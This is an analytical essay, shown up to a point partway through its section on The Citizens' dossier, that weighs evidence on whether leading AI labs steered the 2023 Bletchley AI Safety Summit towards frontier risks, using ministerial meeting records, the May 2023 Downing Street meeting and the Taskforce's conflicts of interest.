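# Did the leading AI labs shape the frontier focus of the 2023 Bletchley summit?

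## The summit, the accusation and what would count as evidence

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, about 150 government and industry leaders attended, including the American vice president Kamala Harris and Elon Musk. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the purpose as finding next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as GPT-4, then the most powerful model open to the public. Three companies led the field: OpenAI, which makes GPT-4 and ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded;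 and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Critics charge that these three labs steered the government towards that narrow subject.

On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined a year later. The declaration's opening paragraphs concern AI already used in housing, hiring, health care and the courts, and in them the signatories called fairness, privacy, bias and human rights "critically important". Most of the rest concerns the frontier, which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, plus some narrower systems that could do harm. They feared both deliberate misuse and loss of control over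 systems whose abilities nobody fully understands. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed that companies building such systems bear a particularly strong responsibility for making them safe. The signatories undertook to study these risks together, develop their own national policies and meet again in 2024.

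The summit's participants made no enforceable commitments, and Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, reported from Bletchley that officials did not even try to agree on binding limits. But Sunak announced that AI companies would give governments early access to their models for safety tests. He also turned the Taskforce, the AI research team his government had launched earlier that year, into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

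### The accusation and the people who made it

Proponents of the accusation would argue roughly as follows. The companies that build frontier models had the most to gain from a summit about frontier models. Talk of machines that might one day help terrorists or escape human control makes their products sound powerful and draws attention to future harms, for which regulators cannot yet fine anyone. It also makes a few firms look like the only ones qualified to give advice. The British government was short of expertise and wanted investment, so it took their advice. It gave the firms' chief executives access, relied on advisers with ties to the industry and treated the firms' own safety policies as a model for everyone. It gave little or no hearing to the people AI systems already harm. Any rules that come out of such a process will suit the firms.

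Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, told Perrigo that there had been a "complete industry capture of this conversation". Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, complained to PoliticsHome that the government was letting businesses that profit from AI set the country's agenda. IRIS, a French institute for international affairs, was more guarded, writing in *Bletchley Park AI Summit* that the agenda "could seem biased" towards the industry giants. Scientific American pointed out that the term "frontier AI" echoed the name of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own self-policing body. That is weak evidence, because a shared term shows that two groups talk to each other but not which of them is leading.

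Kak and Burke belong to a camp of civil society groups and AI ethics researchers that wants governments to regulate AI companies more strictly, starting with discrimination, surveillance and working conditions. Its members suspect that talk of catastrophe lets companies avoid responsibility for what their products do now. Computer Weekly reported that more than 100 trade unions and civil society organisations criticised the summit in an open letter of 30 October 2023.

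The other camp consists of rival firms and investors who favour open models, which anyone can download and modify. It includes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave away its Llama models. These critics fear that safety rules would burden open developers and leave the market to the biggest closed labs. *The case for a little AI regulation*, an article in the newsletter Platformer from the week of the summit, replied that not every safety rule amounts to regulatory capture, and that even some challengers of the big firms were asking the government to step in. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) went further and questioned the sincerity of such complaints, because the companies and investors who made them stood to gain if people believed them. That is a fair reason for doubt, but the accusation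 could still be true.

So the same charge came from people who thought Britain would regulate AI too little and from people who thought it would regulate too much. Some critics don't fit clearly into either group. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, which distributes open models, told Scientific American that she grew suspicious because so many companies signed up so willingly to a risk-based approach. She wanted one based on people's rights instead.

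Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, defended the summit. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he argued that it had helped the world make progress on AI safety, but granted that the agreements contained little detail and that some of the critics' concerns were legitimate.

### Three claims in one

People who say that the labs captured Bletchley usually mean at least one of three things. The first is agenda-setting, which is influence over which problems get discussed rather than what is decided about them. The second is a conflict of interest, which is a private stake that could sway a public duty or reasonably appear to. The third is regulatory capture in the strict sense, where public rules or bodies come to serve the industry they oversee, whether or not anyone intended it.

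An invented case shows how a company can set an agenda without a conflict of interest or capture. A town council plans a public meeting on food safety, and one large dairy supplies most of the town's milk. The dairy's owner persuades the mayor to spend the evening on raw milk, which small farms sell and the dairy does not, and to leave restaurant kitchens for another day. The owner has set the agenda, but if no councillor has a stake in the dairy, and the council ends the evening by ordering expensive tests on every litre the dairy sells, then nobody had a conflict of interest and the dairy has not captured the council.

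In another version of the story, the local hospital proposes the topic after an outbreak, and the councillor chairing the meeting owns a tenth of the dairy. She has a conflict of interest even if she votes for the expensive tests.

Suppose instead that she owns no shares, but the hospital is still part of the case. The town has no laboratory, so its inspectors use the dairy's own testing manual, which is lax. Over the years they approve milk that makes children ill and close small farms that use other methods. This is capture, even though the dairy didn't choose the subject and had no friend on the council.

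The distinction matters for Bletchley because the summit made no rules. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture and attended, told Perrigo that such gatherings lay the groundwork for policy rather than make it. If he is right, the two days offered plenty of room for agenda-setting but very little for capture in the strict sense. A critic who wants to prove capture has to look at what the government and its new institute did afterwards.

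Scholars do not agree on the strict sense of capture, either. In the classic account, which the economist George Stigler gave in 1971, established firms welcome tough rules such as licences because these keep newcomers out. The open-model camp has this account in mind. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a paper on technology regulation, defines capture far more broadly as the process by which special interests affect state intervention in any form. By that definition, a lab that changes even one line of a summit programme has engaged in capture. Wei and colleagues require industry influence to have produced a policy outcome that goes against the public interest, so influence that leads to good policy doesn't count.

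Their definition is the most useful of these for Bletchley, but to show capture under it, a critic has to show that the focus on frontier AI was bad for the public. That depends on how dangerous frontier AI is, which meeting records cannot settle. People who think the catastrophic risks are real will see labs giving a government good advice, while people who think the risks are fanciful will see a diversion.

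### What experts say about the channels of influence

Wei and colleagues also tried to find out how companies exert influence in practice. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, each 40 to 60 minutes long, with people who work on AI policy: a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank staff and grantmakers. Most were in the United States; three interviews were with people from European think tanks and one with an expert at a British think tank. The team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a list of 15 channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time. Two team members then independently sorted the answers.

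| Channel | What happens | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems, data and measures officials attend to | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies argue their case directly, in meetings, hearings and lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund or promote researchers, who then inform officials | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold, select or distort what officials learn | 9 |
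| Status | Officials defer to people of high standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists and news outlets | 7 |
| Revolving door | Staff move between companies and government | 3 to 6 |
| Relationship networks | Officials listen to people in their social circle | 3 to 6 |
| Group identity | Officials listen to people they see as their own kind | 3 to 6 |
| Private regulator capture | Companies influence auditors and standards bodies | 3 to 6 |
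| Public relations | Companies campaign to change public opinion | 3 to 6 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give money or favours to politicians or staff | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies stall the process | 1 |
| Information overload | Companies bury officials in material | 1 |
| Private threats | Companies threaten lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |

Agenda-setting ranks first, which fits the complaint about Bletchley. The British interviewee, whose account fits it even better, said that companies put on workshops and presentations for policymakers and in doing so frame which harms count as the important ones. But Wei and colleagues use the term broadly, to also include default standards, the choice of safety metrics and dragging an argument into technical detail. Some of the 15 interviews may therefore concern something other than the choice of topic.

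More importantly, the numbers record expert opinion. They count the interviews in which experts mentioned a channel, after the researchers had put it on a list, and don't measure how often companies use it or whether it changes any decision. A channel mentioned in one interview might have affected policy more than one mentioned in 15. The sample was small and not random, and the questions concerned American policy. Most of the interviewees did not think that American policy was captured, though many disliked how much influence the industry had. They mainly feared weak regulation or none. Companies using rules to hold back competitors came up in only three interviews, and in one of these the expert dismissed the idea, arguing that models costing a billion dollars to train already keep newcomers out. On this point the experts were closer to the civil society critics than to the open-model camp.

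A newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), uses news reports instead of opinions. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 articles, 26 of which were Reuters reports from the months around Bletchley and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The method relies heavily on judgement. Two people read each article separately, and before they discussed their choices and reached agreement, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their list of 11 arguments that accompany capture is more useful for judging Bletchley. The most common are that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape. None is that AI could cause a catastrophe, so if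 the labs did use fear to steer the British government, their method was very different from the industry's usual one.

### Four questions to ask of every case

Neither study can show whether the labs decided what the summit was about. Finding out requires examining each alleged channel of influence separately, with the help of four questions.

Diaries, guest lists and press reports can often show what access the labs had. On the eve of the summit, for example, the technology minister Michelle Donelan told a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities, as Perrigo reported. This shows access but not who had persuaded whom, because a minister who wants investment has reason to say this without a lab's prompting. Access also means little without a comparison. The government told the UK Parliament that it had gathered views from hundreds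 of British stakeholders before the summit, so the evidence needs to show who had access early, while the subject was still undecided. One of the European experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought the stage before anyone writes a draft might matter most, because that is when the framing is decided.

Anyone who claims that a conflict of interest shaped the summit's scope needs to identify who had the conflict and what role they played in setting the scope. If an adviser held shares in an AI company but had no say over the scope, the shares do not explain it. Holding them may still be improper, and a House of Lords committee warned in February 2024 about the wider danger of regulatory capture.

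To judge whether the summit's focus matched what the labs wanted, we need a record of their preferences from before the decision. Without one, almost any outcome could look like a success for them. A focus on catastrophic risk might spare a company scrutiny of its current products, but it might equally lead to inspections and licensing. The labs also compete with one another and may not have wanted the same thing.

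The hardest question, and the one accusers most often skip, is whether the summit would have focused on frontier AI without the labs. The release of ChatGPT a year earlier had drawn governments' attention everywhere to existential risk from AI, until then a niche concern. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training large AI systems. Many in the industry dismissed the pause as unenforceable, so some of the alarm that reached ministers came from people the companies disagreed with. Two days before the summit, President Biden ordered American developers to notify the government when they train potentially dangerous models. That weakens the idea that only British insiders could have produced a frontier agenda, but only somewhat, since the same companies also had access in Washington. Timing gives better evidence. The accusation is weaker if a minister already held a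 view before meeting the labs, or if the government turned down a lab's request. It is stronger if a policy changed within days of a private meeting and nothing else that happened in those days could explain the change.

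## The Downing Street meeting of May 2023 and the change in British policy

On 24 May 2023 Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. His government had promised AI developers light-touch regulation eight weeks earlier, and it announced a summit on AI safety two weeks after the meeting. This timing makes 24 May the most likely day for the labs to have changed British policy, if they did so in a single day.

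### From the white paper to the summit

The government published its white paper on AI regulation on 29 March. Ministers wanted a framework that was "proportionate, future-proof and pro-innovation", according to a law firm's briefing, Lewis Silkin's *UK Government adopts pro-innovation regulatory approach in new AI White Paper* (2023). In the white paper, the government warned that a "heavy-handed and rigid approach can stifle innovation" and slow the adoption of AI. Ministers preferred to regulate AI according to where people use it, and were wary of setting up a new regulator. Hayward's *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (2023) explains that existing bodies such as the Health and Safety Executive would handle AI within their own fields.

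By then ministers had already promised a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. Donelan's *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* described it to Parliament as a joint team of government and industry that would build up British capability. Computer Weekly's *UK taskforce set to drive generative AI safety and opportunities* traced the plan to the Integrated Review, the government's review of foreign and security policy.

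On 24 April the Taskforce got its first £100 million. Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom Announces that it Will Devote £100 Million* (2023) described the aim as "safe and reliable" models that would rival ChatGPT and give Britain "sovereign" capabilities, with pilots in public services within six months. insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023) reprinted ministers' promise that the Taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability so that the public and businesses would trust these systems enough to adopt them. Ministers were therefore already using the word "safety" a month before the Downing Street meeting, but they mostly meant making AI dependable enough for people to use.

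On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 scientists and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mentions the experts' warning before it mentions the labs. Five days later Sunak told a technology conference in London that leading on AI also meant leading on AI safety, and that the labs had pledged "early or priority access" to their models.

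Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, acknowledged the change in emphasis when he gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee on 28 November 2023, in a hearing published as *Large language models* (2023). The chair, Baroness Stowell, asked about the apparent shift from opportunity to risk, and Camrose replied that the choice between safety and innovation might be a false dichotomy. When she asked again whether the government had moved to "safety first" after the white paper, he said, "I do acknowledge that." He added that the white paper's tone, though not its content, had perhaps stressed innovation at the expense of safety, and that the Taskforce and the summit had since taken so much effort that ministers necessarily talked a lot about safety. That is true but doesn't explain why ministers took on the work. Neither Camrose nor Stowell mentioned the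 meeting of 24 May in this exchange.

The change in policy was also smaller than it looks. Ministers redirected money, staff and diplomacy, but they kept the white paper's plan for regulation and did not propose a law on frontier models. A week after the meeting, Hayward still described the government as "keenly light touch".

### Two accounts of the meeting

Chloe Smith, standing in for Donelan as technology secretary, also attended the meeting. The UK government published its readout, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the same day. According to the readout, Sunak and his guests discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". They also discussed safety measures, voluntary steps the labs were considering, and international cooperation. The chief executives agreed to work closely with the Taskforce and to help Britain's approach keep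 up with the technology. The government defended its white paper as "agile" and called Britain well placed to lead the international discussion. The readout contains nothing about a summit or access to models.

Both appear in a fuller account, TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (January 2025). Sunak and his officials sat across the cabinet room table from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and some of their advisers. After polite talk about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to discuss the risks. He asked why they had signed a worrying declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to the summit Britain was planning for November, and each of them agreed to let the government test models before release.

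If this is right, the meeting cannot have given Sunak the idea of a summit, because he was already inviting people to it. The labs also did not have to persuade him to worry.

The declaration in TIME's account is plainly the extinction statement, but that statement came out six days after the meeting. The chief executives may have signed it earlier and Sunak may have seen an advance copy, or the sources may have confused two separate memories. TIME relied, some 20 months later, on two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, and their account reflects well on Sunak. The readout confirms that existential threats came up, but not who raised them.

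Even if this account is accurate in every detail, it does not rule out influence by the labs. Sunak was asking about a text that all three of his guests had signed, so their view had already reached him, whatever they said at the meeting.

### Whom ministers met, and what is missing from the record

The labs' warning had probably reached Sunak months before the May 2023 meeting. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), an investigation for the New Statesman, is based on dozens of interviews with officials and others, most of them anonymous. According to Dunn, Henry de Zoete, an adviser who had once worked with Altman in Silicon Valley, arrived in Downing Street in 2022. He told the head of the civil service that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had gone to the White House to warn that they did not fully understand what their models were doing. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear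 the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing deepfake of his own voice.

That was probably the meeting of 13 February, the only one with OpenAI listed in the UK government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, January to March 2023* (2023). Officials recorded its purpose as AI in public services and a demonstration of a language model, and did not mention risk, so these one-line descriptions are a poor guide to what people discussed.

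The UK government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2023* (2023) shows that Sunak also met DeepMind alone on 24 April, the day the government announced the Taskforce's funding. The stated topic was the opportunities and risks of "frontier" AI. However, the list was published in October 2023, when the government was using the word widely, and officials may have written the description after the meeting. It is therefore only weak evidence that the summit's vocabulary was already in use in April.

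The government publishes such lists for all ministers. The table gives the main entries on AI for Sunak, the technology secretary (Donelan, or Smith from May to July) and Camrose between January 2023 and the summit.

| Whom they met | Sunak | Technology secretary | Camrose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading labs | OpenAI, 13 February; DeepMind, 24 April; all three, 24 May | DeepMind, 26 April, 24 August, 9 October; Anthropic, 27 April, 14 June, 29 August; OpenAI, 9 October | DeepMind, at a roundtable, 14 June |
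| Academics and learned societies | None | Geoffrey Hinton, 10 May; Nigel Shadbolt, 8 June; Yoshua Bengio, 17 October; Royal Society, 25 October | Hinton, 10 May; roundtables, 13 June, 12 and 25 October |
| Trade unions | None | At a roundtable, 29 August | At a roundtable, 13 June |
| Civil society, think tanks and foundations | Hoover Institution, 6 September; Gates Foundation, 12 October; Schmidt Futures, 30 October | Roundtables, 29 August and 25 October | Roundtables, 13 June and 12 October; Which? and Connected by Data, 30 October |

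The labs clearly had better access. Donelan, the technology secretary, met one of them on its own seven times. The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, shared one of her roundtables with seven other organisations on the same day that she met Anthropic alone, according to the UK government's *DSIT ministerial meetings, July to September 2023*. Camrose was more open to outsiders, but he held his June roundtables with universities, unions and campaigners six days after Sunak had announced the summit, as the UK government's *DSIT ministerial meetings, April to June 2023* (2023) shows. He met the consumer group Which? and the campaign group Connected by Data two days before the summit opened, according to the UK government's *DSIT ministerial meetings, October to December 2023* (2024).

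Sunak's later meeting lists make it less likely that the labs had constant access to him. The UK government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, July to September 2023* includes only Google among the three labs, in July, and its *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, October to December 2023* (2024) includes no separate meeting with any of them. Other companies had access too. Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the safety agenda, saw Sunak on 11 April and Donelan on 24 April. Dunn quotes a former official who remembered Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complaining that the focus on safety was "putting people off AI". Meta's displeasure was not enough to change the plan.

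The government says in its defence that it consulted widely. Camrose told the Lords that ministers had held 100 individual engagements before the summit. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's summary of the consultation, reports 24 events, many of them with partners such as the Royal Society, the British Academy and the trade association techUK. But by the government's own account, this consultation took place after it had published the summit's five objectives. Participants raised bias, deepfakes and jobs, but the consultation came too late for them to choose the summit's subject.

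This record has many gaps and some errors. The UK government's *DSIT ministerial gifts, hospitality, travel and meetings with external organisations* (2023), the index to the ministry's files, starts in April 2023, so it does not cover the weeks in which ministers finished the white paper. The files leave out advisers like de Zoete. Smith's entries omit the meeting of 24 May, although the readout lists her as present. Palantir, an American data company, is missing from the ministry's entry for a roundtable with AI firms on 1 June but appears on the attendee list in the UK government's *Technology Secretary holds roundtable with leading AI innovators*. The ministry also left out the name of the person with whom Camrose discussed AI on 27 September.

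Even a perfect list of ministers' meetings would give only names, dates and a few words on the purpose. Members of the public have to file freedom-of-information requests to get agendas, briefing papers and minutes, as mySociety's *Opening up government ministers' meetings with lobbyists* (2023) explains. Such requests produced the documents behind Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025), which show that Peter Kyle, a later technology secretary, met Hassabis in February 2025 and asked for a further talk about artificial general intelligence. No comparable notes from 24 May 2023 appear to be public. A few weeks before the summit, the ministry also declined to tell the campaign group The Citizens who was coming, according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government's AI Summit* (2023).

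### Did the meeting cause the turn?

The timing of the meeting and the rank of the people involved are both evidence of the labs' influence. Sunak gave the labs' chief executives their own meeting, but did not do the same for any union or academic, and the government announced the summit within a fortnight. Its June press release listed the meeting among the discussions that preceded the summit and included praise from Hassabis and Amodei.

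Other events that month make it harder to infer the labs' influence from the timing. On 4 May, Altman and Amodei joined the heads of Microsoft and Google for a meeting with senior American officials. The White House announced it in terms very similar to Downing Street's, so Sunak may have been keeping up with Washington. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, also discussed AI in Hiroshima a few days before he met the labs.

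Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, also met ministers in London. He saw Smith and Camrose on 10 May, and the UK government's *Cabinet Office ministerial meetings, April to June 2023* (2023) lists a talk on AI risks with another minister, Alex Burghart, on 18 May. Dunn, who heard about the Burghart meeting from someone present, places it closer to the release of ChatGPT. In that account, Hinton said that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the US Capitol by tweeting alone, and asked what a superintelligence on Twitter could get people to do. Hinton had worked at Google for about a decade and had left only days before his first meeting with ministers. He no longer spoke for a lab, however, and he met three ministers before the chief executives met Sunak later that month.

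Some of the alarm predated the May 2023 meeting. Lizzie Greenhalgh, an official who appeared beside Camrose in the Lords, said the AI Council, an independent advisory committee, had helped bring about the Taskforce. The government had since disbanded the council, and Camrose rejected the suggestion that the council had failed to alert ministers to the technology.

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, dates British concern about catastrophic risk to around 2012, when DeepMind's progress began to worry people, though debate about regulation at the time centred on bias and discrimination. By 2022 the government had settled on its light-touch strategy. ChatGPT then strengthened the fear that this would not be enough, and the government responded with the summit and the UK institute. The May meeting plays only a small part in this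 account. The centre is not neutral, however. It studies the risks of advanced AI, took part in Donelan's roundtable of 29 August, and is on the guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), so a history in which ministers responded sensibly to a real danger suits it. Even in this account, a lab's work, if not its lobbying, first caused the concern.

Sunak also wanted a role for Britain. ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported that he hoped to persuade Biden to back British leadership on AI, with a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* noted that, after Brexit, Britain had no seat on the Trade and Technology Council, where the United States and the European Union coordinate policy. Hayward reported that the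 White House had turned down British proposals for a similar arrangement. Britain also controlled no leading model, since Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. Dunn concludes that the only role left for Britain was as convener.

This ambition explains very well why Sunak wanted a summit, but less well why the summit focused on catastrophic risk, since Britain could have held one on AI and jobs, or on AI and elections. Still, catastrophic risk suited a host in Sunak's position. It crosses borders, so it needs an international meeting, and the European Union was already far ahead on rules for everyday uses of AI.

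The meeting of 24 May probably did not start the change in policy. By then the Taskforce existed, ministers had heard Hinton, and, if TIME's sources are right, Sunak was already planning the summit. The meeting gave him the labs' cooperation, without which a summit on frontier AI would have had little substance. The months of briefings before the meeting make a better case for lab influence, since they began before the white paper and Sunak's own adviser arranged them. Even these did not change policy immediately. The government heard from OpenAI in February and still published a white paper about innovation in March.

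The June announcement also weakens the case that the labs settled the summit's scope in May, because Sunak did not confine the summit to frontier AI. According to the press release, it would consider "the risks of AI, including frontier systems", which left room for hiring software or facial recognition. The government published the narrower objectives on 4 September. Donelan had met DeepMind on 24 August and Anthropic on 29 August, the day she also heard from the Trades Union Congress and other outside groups. Officials may have drafted the objectives before any of these meetings. But if the labs did press for a narrower summit, the notes from late August are more likely to contain evidence of it than those from May.

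## The Taskforce's people: appointments, investments and later jobs

By late August 2023, people who had invested in AI companies, worked for them or led institutes that took their money were joining the Taskforce or helping to prepare the summit. The labs may therefore not have needed meetings with ministers to make their views known. In the second half of October, The Citizens, the campaign group that had tried to get the guest list, published a dossier on some of these people and called the Taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest".

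These ties are of several kinds, and some matter much more than others. Someone who owns shares in a lab gets richer when the lab does well. Someone who used to work there may still have friends there, or may have left because of a disagreement. A research grant gives the researcher a reason not to annoy the funder. People who simply believe that AI could cause a catastrophe have no private stake in a summit on the subject, but they may easily overlook other topics it could cover.

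### Ian Hogarth's shares

On 18 June 2023, 11 days after Sunak announced the summit, the government named Ian Hogarth chair of the Taskforce. Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and was a partner at the venture capital firm Plural. He had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. As chair he took no pay and, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, answered directly to Sunak and the technology secretary.

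He had also invested his own money in companies the Taskforce would deal with. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the Taskforce, recorded these investments in a register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. Officials decided that four holdings fell directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic; Conjecture, Connor Leahy's safety company; Lakera, which makes security tools for AI; and Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

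Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at their price in June 2023, when he became chair, regardless of their value on the day of the sale. Nothing he did as chair could therefore increase what he got for them. Any increase after June presumably went to the buyer. He kept whatever he had gained before June, but he had no public power then.

He did not sell the Stability AI shares on these terms. DSIT recorded that he had "made arrangements" to receive no personal gain from them, but did not describe the arrangements. He also sold his shares in Faculty, a British AI company, although officials had ruled it out of scope. He promised to stay out of purchasing decisions that involved companies he had invested in, and to keep what he learned in government from his outside interests.

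The weakest part of the agreement concerns Plural, where Hogarth kept working. He withdrew from the firm's decisions on companies directly within the Taskforce's scope, but the rules exempted money he held as a passive minority investor in a collective fund. This exemption is normal, but it left Hogarth, a venture capitalist, with an interest in a healthy market for AI companies. That interest is much vaguer than a stake in Anthropic, and it doesn't obviously favour a summit on catastrophic risks.

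His four holdings also gave him different incentives. Stability AI gave its models away and had reason to fear rules designed around the big closed labs. Conjecture and Lakera stood to gain if governments took safety seriously. Of the four, only Anthropic is among the labs critics accuse of steering the summit.

Hogarth probably still owned some of these shares when the government published the summit's objectives on 4 September. Eight days later he told a Lords committee that the commercial side of the sales was a reason to delay publication "until it is all done". The frozen price matters most for this period, because without it he could have profited from a rise in Anthropic's value while his team prepared for the summit.

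Hogarth cannot have had much to do with the decision to hold a summit, since Sunak announced it before Hogarth took the job. But he may have influenced the narrowing of its scope over the summer. The government had told the Taskforce to concentrate on safety research before the summit, and Hogarth said in September that his team had chosen to put national security risks first. Nobody has shown that he wrote the summit's objectives, but he was one of the few people well placed to influence them.

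### "Marking their own homework"

Hogarth gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September 2023, two months before it questioned Camrose. The transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), contains his fullest public case for the Taskforce.

Hogarth said that over the previous decade brilliant academics such as Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had moved to private companies, which could pay for the computing power that advanced AI needs. As a result, he said, the companies knew far more about their systems than any government did, and only they could test them properly. He called OpenAI's published account of its safety tests on GPT-4 an "earnest" effort, but he did not want the state to rely on companies "marking their own homework". When he arrived at DSIT, he said, it had one person with a background in machine learning, who had dropped out of a PhD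 to advise the technology secretary. Eleven weeks later he had ten people with expertise in frontier AI, although private employers were offering such people ten times the pay.

This is an argument for watching the labs more closely, which one would not expect from someone acting on their behalf. However, the labs had already promised the Taskforce early access to their models, so nothing in the argument went against their stated wishes. It also rests on the assumption that frontier models are what the government most needs to examine, which the civil society critics disputed.

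Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, made a similar complaint, pointing out that the Taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Mary Warnock, whose 1980s report led to Britain's law on embryo research, was a philosopher, not a biologist. Harding asked how the Taskforce would protect vulnerable people in everyday life, and worried that it was hiring from a single discipline.

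Hogarth asked for patience and said the board would grow. He pointed to Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising family doctor, as a member from outside AI and national security. He had invited her to represent doctors whose patients arrive with a diagnosis from ChatGPT. He said the Taskforce was starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons because experts were warning about them and a small team has to focus, and that it could turn to other risks and opportunities later. He added that security failures also harm ordinary people, citing the WannaCry attack, which disrupted more than 80 National Health Service trusts.

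Harding accepted that Stokes-Lampard was an answer to her question, and the government later moved further towards her position. In late October the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that it had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating the social harms of frontier models. But these people arrived after the government had set the summit's objectives. If the most urgent problems come first and a summit takes place before the others are addressed, that order determines the summit's subject. Hogarth's explanation is reasonable, and it also describes how one group of experts set an agenda.

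Two other witnesses at the same hearing disagreed with parts of his account. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who had worked with the government for seven years, was "a little annoyed" to hear that it lacked expertise. He wondered why the security work was not in the Ministry of Defence, and warned that big technology companies' interest in closed systems created "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". Ben Brooks of Stability AI welcomed Hogarth's appointment but wanted money for the whole industry, not only for frontier models, which he said came from "two, three or maybe four companies".

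### The Citizens' dossier

The Citizens examined four people: Matt Clifford, Paul Christiano, Yoshua Bengio and David Krueger. It argued that a "combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy" explained why the summit would deal with remote dangers instead of present harms. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of effort, and many of its members and funders prioritize catastrophic risk from AI. The table groups the ties in the dossier by type.

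| Person | Financial ties | Past employment | Research money | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford | DeepMind's co-founders invested in his company, Entrepreneur First | No lab | None listed | None listed |
| Christiano | Unclear whether he kept an interest in OpenAI | OpenAI, until 2021 | Effective altruist funders supported his research centre | Effective altruism |
| Bengio | ServiceNow, a software company, bought his start-up | Adviser to ServiceNow | Google gave his institute about $10 million from 2016 | None listed |
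| Krueger | None listed | Freelance mentor for a careers charity in the movement | About $2.34 million from effective altruist funders | Effective altruism |

Clifford is the most important of the four, because he worked on the summit itself. According to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, he was the prime minister's representative to it from 1 August to 2 November 2023. He was also vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) presented this overlap as proof of good coordination. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people who want to start technology companies, and was on sabbatical from it. Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in the firm in 2017 and 2022.

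The money went from DeepMind's founders to Clifford's company, so Clifford would not have got richer if DeepMind did well out of the summit. But he had a reason to stay on good terms with Hassabis, an investor in the business he planned to return to, and the government should have said publicly how it dealt with that. Two founders' personal investments in a fund with many backers don't support The Citizens' description of him as "deep in Google money".

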